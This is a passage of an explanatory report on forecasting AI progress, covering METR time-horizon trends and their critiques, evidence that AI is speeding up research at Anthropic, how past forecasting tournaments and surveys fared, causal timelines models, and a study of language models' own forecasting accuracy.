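Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem, which is that a tenfold increase in human time may not always make tasks harder for an AI by the same amount. In October 2026 they reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that it does over most of the range, but hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump.

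For example, suppose each doubling of the time a task takes humans normally adds one unit of difficulty, but only a quarter of a unit between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI that gains one unit of ability a year would take a year to go from a one-minute horizon to two minutes, about a year to go from two minutes to 30, and another year to reach an hour. Its horizon would grow much faster in the second year, even though its ability kept improving at the same rate.

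Nguyen and Fithian's two statistical models predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight-line method on all 12 measures, which included versions of the Brier score. But the flat stretch can't explain the recent speed-up, because the newest AI models' horizons are far above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to those of the straight-line method. They do not dispute the exponential growth.

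*BRIDGE* (2026) found a strong straight-line relation between task difficulty and the logarithm of human time, which explained 81% of the variation. The relation could still be flat in the middle, since a line can fit well overall and be wrong over part of its range. METR's tasks go up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relation stays straight for longer tasks, so a future bend in the chart might again come from the tasks.

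Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published in late November, allowed for people's failed attempts, small samples and guessed times. No variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, though the horizons changed a lot. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

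Multiplying every human completion time by the same number multiplies every horizon by that number, which leaves the doubling time unchanged. Horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours might become 2, 4 and 8, but they still double at the same intervals. An error that grows with task length is more harmful because it changes the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one possible source of it. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short for a typical engineer. The newest models' horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be even shorter than METR reports.

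None of this addresses the complaint that the tasks are unrealistic. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that METR scores its tasks automatically, that none involves working with others, and that few have penalties for mistakes. He also calls the sample of human testers small and biased. Even a real trend on such tasks can be a poor predictor of performance on ordinary work.

### Tasks from inside the companies

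Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares the benchmark with records of the work that AI companies' own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, these records imply horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks. The METR horizons that Naam converted from ECI scores were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

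Some of that gap was to be expected, because METR's testers are skilled programmers who are new to the task, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. The remaining factor of three or four is presumably there because real work is messier. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.

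Yet the success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* rose quickly. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's figures. The other two come from fitting those figures with the kind of curve METR uses, with each range of task lengths represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
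| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. This can happen because success came to depend less on task length. The kind of work mattered a great deal. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. An AI that reliably fails at some kinds of work will have a short 80% horizon even if it handles very long tasks of other kinds.

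These estimates are rough, especially at 80%, where the curve extends far below the shortest tasks in the table. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly chance, since Naam adjusted the success rates first. Staff may also hand over harder work as the AI improves, which would hide some of its progress. Still, the company data suggest that the speed-up was much larger for tasks AI can do half the time than for tasks people can depend on it to do, though they don't show that the break was an illusion.

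### One S-curve on top of another

Even a real speed-up may not last. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in February that a levelling-off fitted METR's data about as well as continued exponential growth. They first fitted a single S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens out. They estimated that its *inflection point*, where growth starts to slow, had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

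They then proposed modelling AI capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model, which improved as companies increased its size and training data, and one for reasoning. If the first curve flattens just as the second starts to rise quickly, the product can keep rising without a visible break. They dated the two inflection points to November 2024 and June 2026. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential projection until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off.

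The single S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. That comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues admit. They fitted their curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. All the curves were also judged on the same data used to fit them.

The forecasts have since fared badly. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its final height at the inflection point. METR's longest horizon was about one hour in March 2025, so even if the fitted curve had reached two hours by June, it could never have exceeded four. In February 2026, even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon was above four hours.

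The two-part model failed in a less obvious way. It was supposed to match METR's projection until July 2026, when a seven-month doubling time, starting from one hour in March 2025, gives about five hours. But Mythos Preview had already reached roughly 16 hours in May, so both curves were much too low before they were due to separate. METR's November update also shows no levelling-off, although it came less than five months after the predicted turn.

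Ge and colleagues said they were trying to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They expect progress to level off unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives. This broader idea has not been refuted, partly because anyone can attribute continued growth to a new S-curve. To test it, someone would have to name the next breakthrough in advance and say when its effect should fade.

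### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The next break could come from AI helping to build better AI. If it makes research faster, better models arrive sooner and can then help more. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the speed-up on well-specified tasks at about 2 times and said 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The comparison period began in March 2024 and already included the first reasoning models, so this would be a second break, in addition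 to the one Epoch found.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to build models) had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this share was uncertain. Taken at face value, the estimates mean that Anthropic made 1.9 years of progress in one year, and that AI accounted for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 years. People were still in charge of the research and mostly used AI as an assistant. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

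There are several reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR noted that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Naam says much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs.

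The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely. An earlier Anthropic estimate, which excluded the newest of these models, was 1.7.

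Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important point, the share of the speed-up due to AI. METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

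Anthropic's safety commitments depend partly on the answer. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached that point. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

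AI could also be helping a great deal at a company whose trend hasn't bent. Suppose research gets harder each year, so that the same effort yields 80% as much progress as the year before. If AI raises researchers' output by 25% in that time, the two effects cancel and the trend stays straight. Progress would slow if AI's contribution stopped growing while the research kept getting harder.

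## How well did forecasts of AI progress hold up?

Most forecasters did not expect the speed-up in AI progress. Some early evidence comes from a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts debated threats to humanity. It ran from June to October 2022, ending just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

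Among them were questions about three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). A fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did better on all four than either group had thought likely. The table shows the chance each group had given to results that good, as reported in the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

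| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The average of 9.7%, for things that all happened, makes the forecasters' calibration look worse than it was, because each row asks about the exact level that AI reached. On a tenth of such questions, even perfectly calibrated forecasters will have given a result at least that high a chance of 10% or less.

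Four low figures together are more worrying than one, but how much more depends on whether the questions were independent. If they were, calibrated forecasters would get an average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% in only about one in 1,000 sets of four, and one as low as the experts' 24.6% about 4% of the time. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved. If they had depended on nothing else, the four questions would amount to one, and averages that low would occur 9.7% and 24.6% of the time. The true probabilities lie between these two cases. The experts' average could easily come from decent calibration and one shared surprise. The superforecasters' average is harder to explain this way, though it is much weaker evidence of poor calibration than four separate failures would be.

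Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore be partly due to general optimism about technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

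Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple baselines, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about slow-moving quantities and unlikely events that did not happen. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change baseline and none that it beat the trend baseline. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on long-run risk, so the results do not show which side was right about the danger from AI.

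### A panel that keeps forecasting

The institute now surveys a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

One early question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) records answers from 277 experts, collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median probability was 60%. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

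On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof by one of its internal systems that the equations of fluid motion can break down, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer code, and independent checkers confirmed it the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

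A forecast of 60% for something that happened is respectable, with a Brier score of 0.16. The timing was more surprising. If the chance was the same every year, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 implies about a 6% chance in the first year, and even an 81% chance implies only about 10%.

Even after the first proof, forecasters do not seem to have expected the second. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AI to solve one was December 2035, but that question was much stricter. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof would not count, because Alpöge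 guided the work.

The panel also underestimated AI at programming. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The median forecast was about five years too late, but GPT-5.2's score is based on very few problems. A reader of the post pointed out that the model had solved five of 15, and that earlier models had together already solved three.

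In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

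The experts' median forecast was that the 80% horizon would grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December. That means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original trend, though the experts may have reached their forecast some other way. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months instead, it would reach about 7.6 hours.

The panel has slightly raised its expectations. It uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

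### A survey that did better

People who expected fast progress made better forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
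|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

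These forecasters had a large advantage over the 2022 group because OpenAI had just announced o3, an early reasoning model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. At least some of them could therefore see that the pace of progress had changed.

Survey respondents still underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, while it actually grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

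The survey also asked about the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and it did. Nobody can score the forecasts for persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

### Two people who changed their minds

Cotra came third of the 421. On 14 January 2026, she forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The record was then about five hours, and continuing the trend since 2019 would have given a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Her forecast was somewhat higher because recent growth might have been faster.

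A few weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. Her first forecast implied a doubling time of just under six months, a compromise between the old trend and the recent one. Her second implied about three and a half months, so she had moved entirely to the recent trend.

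It isn't clear that this improved the forecast. Naam cites a later estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful models can complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long. If Todd's estimate assumes the usual 50% success rate, it falls within Cotra's January range and well short of 100 hours. But he extrapolated it from Anthropic's internal capability index, and METR's original tasks are too short to check it.

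The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has interviewed many of the industry's leaders, changed his forecast more. In July 2025 he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to Limitless Podcast. On 13 November 2026 he said AI might match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months, as Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* adds that he expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

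If the yearly chance of AGI were constant, Patel's earlier forecast would have implied even odds by about 2037. His new date is therefore earlier by roughly seven years or more, for a milestone that is probably harder. Outsiders can't assess some of what he has heard. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes him as saying that someone at Anthropic expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months, but would not explain why. His revision shows how a well-connected observer interpreted the events of 2026, but it can't show that his earlier forecast was wrong, because we don't yet know whether AGI will arrive by 2040.

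### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group graded the scenario's early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's valuation took about six months to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion, instead of the predicted two. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the scenario predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the prediction.

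By August, the group put the pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This grade is not directly comparable with the first because it left out older predictions, including those of benchmark scores for mid-2025. The largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, though the group doubts that it chose a good survey to measure this. The scenario also predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this.

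The scenario's forecast of task length is harder to grade because there were two forecast curves. By early 2026, the 80% time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown in the group's first published graph, which contained an error. It was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the group's model that matched the scenario's dates.

But that second curve gets steeper, reaching about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. To get there from the 3.1 hours METR reported in May, the horizon would have to double about every six weeks. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach only about 14 hours. So although the corrected curve was on target at the start of the year, it will probably be far too high by December.

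Naam makes a harsher comparison, in which the original curve, at an 80% success rate, gives tasks over 100 times as long as OpenAI's records of its staff's work imply. Some of this gap arises because the curve described a different kind of task, METR-style software tasks, and its authors had warned that real work could be much harder. Still, anyone who read the curve as a forecast of ordinary work was badly misled.

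*AI 2027* also described faster progress than some of its authors expected. In its scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave 2030 as his median. The group's model at the time gave December 2028, and he had chosen a later date to allow for mistakes in the model.

Some predictions about the use of AI were too high by a wider margin. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He later said this had happened at Anthropic but not everywhere, and that people had read too much into the prediction. Zvi Mowshowitz still considers the prediction clearly wrong in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026).

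In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do?*, written in March 2026, calls this his clearest miss because the best figure so far was $60 billion. A commenter replied that being off by less than a factor of two was not so bad, with months still to go.

### Why some forecasts were too low and others too high

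Forecasts of time horizons were wrong mostly because of the trend they assumed. The panel's medians matched the old doubling time and were nearly out of date before the survey closed. *AI 2027* assumed that growth would keep accelerating and overshot. A steady trend fitted to recent data would have done better than either, but forecasters in early 2026 had only about a year of that data and good reason to wonder whether it was noise.

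Forecasts were often too low for benchmarks and too high for changes that depend on many people or on building things, such as the share of code written by AI, public concern, and carbon capture. Epoch AI suggests that its respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. But there were exceptions to this pattern. SWE-bench Verified scores were lower than both the survey and *AI 2027* predicted, perhaps because the benchmark had little room left for improvement. The direction of an error can also depend as much on who made the forecast as on its subject. For revenue, the survey's median forecast was much too low, *AI 2027*'s forecast for OpenAI was nearly right, and Aschenbrenner's forecast was too high.

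Timing also biases the record towards forecasts that were too low. Suppose there are 100 questions like the one about Millennium problems, and each event really has a 60% chance of happening by 2040. After a year, perhaps six events have happened and the other 94 questions are still open. The event happened in every question resolved so far, so events given a 60% chance seem to happen every time. The panel's time-horizon forecasts have the same problem, since a model can beat them early but nobody can say AI has fallen short until the year ends.

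Questions about the level on a fixed date avoid this bias once the date has passed. Both groups' forecasts were too low on all three benchmark questions of this kind from the 2022 tournament. In the 2025 survey, the median forecasts in the table were about right on two measures, too low on three and too high on two.

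## How can AI capabilities be forecast if the trend may break again?

A forecaster can allow for another break by spreading probability over several possible growth rates. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the longest 50% time horizon of any public model at 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The table shows the horizon a year later under four *regimes*, each with its own average doubling time. The probability weights are illustrative.

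| Doubling time | What it would mean | Horizon in November 2027 | Weight | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | Half the pace of 2019–2025 | 49 hours | 5% | 2 hours |
| 7 months | A return to the pace of 2019–2025 | 89 hours | 15% | 13 hours |
| 3.6 months | No change | 272 hours | 65% | 177 hours |
| 2 months | Another speed-up | 1,728 hours | 15% | 259 hours |

The two slowest regimes have 20% of the weight and the three slowest have 85%, so the median is the third-slowest regime's forecast, 272 hours. The mean is about 450 hours, and more than half of it comes from the fastest regime, which has a 15% chance. If the forecaster cut that chance to 5% and moved the other 10 percentage points to the current pace, the mean would fall by a third and the median wouldn't change. The median and a range are therefore more informative than the mean.

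The outcome is unlikely to match any of the four values exactly, because METR's measurements are noisy and growth is never perfectly steady. If the error is normal on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one doubling, the outcome falls within a factor of two of its regime's value about two thirds of the time. The median is then about 260 hours, and the 80% range runs from 67 to 1,380 hours, or from under two weeks of full-time work to about eight months.

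A break could also come partway through the year. Six months at the current pace followed by six at the old one would give 155 hours, which falls between two of the regimes.

These figures apply only to tasks like METR's. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would reach a 50% horizon of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Horizons are far shorter on real research work, as Naam argues.

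### Where the weights come from

To decide how much weight to give the current pace, a forecaster can start with how often the trend has broken before. METR's record covers about seven years and contains one clear break, which Epoch AI associates with reasoning models, and possibly another since late 2025. Laplace's rule of succession gives a (1 + 1)/(7 + 2) chance of a break in the next year, or 22%. Counting the possible break raises this to 33%. The weights in the table imply a 35% chance.

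With so few past breaks, a forecaster can't infer much about the direction of the next one and also needs evidence about causes. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) argues that growth will probably slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the budget and grows tenfold a year while the whole budget grows threefold, its share rises to about 3%, 11% and 37% over three years. Another year at that rate would take it past 100%, so its growth has to slow before then. The commentary expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November doubling time still means that time horizons are growing tenfold a year.

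There is also evidence for a speed-up. According to Infobae, METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would delay progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about such obstacles several times during its assessment. This evidence justifies giving some probability to a two-month doubling time, but not a specific figure such as 15%.

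A *backtest* applies a forecasting method to past dates and scores the results. In February 2026, the longest time horizon was about 12 hours, while the trend of doubling every seven months implied three hours. A forecaster who gave a 3.6-month doubling time a 15% probability in March 2025 would have had one scenario that implied eight hours, which was much closer to the outcome. But with only one clear break to test on, a backtest can't show whether 15% was the right probability.

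A backtest can also go wrong when the tasks change. METR added longer and harder tasks between February and November 2026, as its longest horizon rose from about 12 hours to 27. That rise would imply a doubling time of nearly eight months, and 27 hours was far below the 100 that Cotra, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, had guessed for December. Anyone who ignored the change in tasks would wrongly conclude that progress had returned to its old pace.

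### What models of the causes add

A trend line contains only dates and scores, so forecasters cannot tell from it when the trend will end. Some instead model the causes of progress, such as computing power, better algorithms and AI's contribution to research.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Model, from the group that wrote *AI 2027*. The model starts from METR's trend and a guess at the time horizon needed for an *Automated Coder*, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. It then adjusts that trend, slowing growth if chips, investment, energy or recruits run short, and speeding it up as AI takes over more of the research. Each doubling may also become easier than the last, on the argument that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite. After coding, the model covers *research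 taste*, skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the model's 33 parameters to eight. Its main equation is

rate of software improvement = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

Here S is the efficiency of AI software, L is human research labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. If AI does half of the tasks, people can work on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much labour. At 99% automation, each gets a hundred times as much. The exponent α determines how much this helps. With α at 0.2, near the middle of the assumed range, doubling the labour speeds up progress by 15%, and a hundredfold increase speeds it up by a factor of 2.5. The higher β is, the faster the difficulty of finding further improvements grows. As AI becomes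 more capable, f rises along a separate S-shaped curve.

Forecasters can use such a model to answer questions that a trend can't. METR assumes that computing power will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. Someone who expects a chip shortage in 2027 can change that assumption and get a new forecast date. The model also helps forecasters identify what is worth measuring, such as the share of research tasks that AI can do.

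Few of those things have been measured well, and the AI Futures Project describes many of its parameters as intuitive guesses. Changing one of them, which controls whether successive doublings get easier, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's version leaves out that parameter and is less sensitive to the rest, but its values are also educated guesses. METR thinks a backtest is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

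In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a method based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. One author, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

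The starting figure is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. With the other assumptions unchanged, starting from 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and starting from 1.04 moves it to spring 2030.

The group's three forecasters also disagreed after weighing the model's results and making their own adjustments. Their median dates for an Automated Coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Their 90th percentiles ranged from 2030 to 2070.

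### A surprise for the causal models

METR's assessment of Anthropic provided an early test of forecasts of AI progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from it that progress there was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

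This figure is also hard to reconcile with METR's simpler model. In that model, AI would have to automate about 93% of research tasks to speed up software progress 1.7 times if α is 0.2, and 78% even if α is 0.35, the top of the assumed range. Yet METR found that people at Anthropic mostly used AI as an assistant. Labour may matter more than the model assumes, or 1.7 may be too high.

Lifland and colleagues kept their model but discarded the simulated paths that did not match the 1.7 estimate. In the remaining paths, the median date for an AI that makes all human researchers obsolete was February 2027. All the authors now expect such an AI during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

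Discarding paths in this way roughly applies Bayes's rule. It works if some of the paths were about right, but it can't add a cause that the model leaves out. It also treats 1.7 as known, although METR would not have been surprised if the total speed-up from all causes was only 1.3.

Kokotajlo's earlier revisions had also been towards faster progress. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median was November 2027. Repeated revisions in one direction may mean that each was too small, much as forecast errors that are all in the same direction suggest a location shift. But three revisions are too few to be sure, and in 2025 the group had moved its forecasts towards slower progress.

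### When more capable models forecast worse

Forecasters could also ask a language model what will happen to AI. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that choosing the most capable model can be a mistake when a series grows faster than linearly and may then turn.

They scored forecasts with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities. A forecast of a quantity implies a probability F(z) that the outcome will be at or below any threshold z. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every threshold:

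CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[outcome ≤ z])² dz.

The term 1[outcome ≤ z] is 1 if the outcome is at or below z, and 0 otherwise. The score is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, and lower is better. If a forecaster names a single number with certainty, the score is the size of the error.

Suppose a disease will cause either 100 or 200 cases, with equal probability. One forecaster gives an 80% chance of 100 cases and a 20% chance of 200. Another gives a 50% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of 1,000. The table shows their expected scores.

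| Forecast | Brier score for "more than 150 cases?" | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on 100 cases, 20% on 200 | 0.34 | 34 cases |
| 50% on 100 cases, 50% on 1,000 | 0.25 | 225 cases |

The forecaster who mentions 1,000 cases scores better on the yes-or-no question, because the true chance of more than 150 cases is 50%. Unlike the score on that question, the CRPS depends on how far above 150 the forecast goes.

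Merrill and colleagues tested 29 models and measured their capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model forecast the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for each series. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, which is positive if more capable models forecast better and negative if they forecast worse.

The clearest test used 50 simulated epidemics. Infections grew exponentially until a public-health intervention reduced transmission and cases eventually fell. The language models were given 60 days of rising figures, without being told what they represented, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models generally did worse, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and performance.

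As a control, the researchers used series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop. More capable models did better on these, with a correlation of +0.61, and also when the drop was permanent. (One appendix describes the control as showing no relation, but the paper never reports a negative one.) So a drop alone was not enough to cause the problem. The more capable models had detected the exponential growth and raised their upper estimates to follow it, while their lower estimates barely moved.

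The researchers found similar results for Covid-19 cases, American house prices and hyperinflation, but they had chosen those series because the trend had turned. Their measles data are better evidence about ordinary use because they cover every American state and season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate records, 1,339 in all. The researchers showed the models 12 weeks of each. The correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead, fell to zero by eight weeks and was −0.42 at 16 weeks.

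The fault did not show up when forecasts were scored as answers to yes-or-no questions. When the researchers converted the 16-week measles forecasts into questions about whether cases would exceed a threshold, more capable models did better at all nine thresholds. In a computer strategy game, they scored the same forecasts both ways and got a correlation of −0.51 with the CRPS and +0.50 with the Brier score. Most benchmarks for AI forecasting use only yes-or-no questions, so they could not have revealed the problem.

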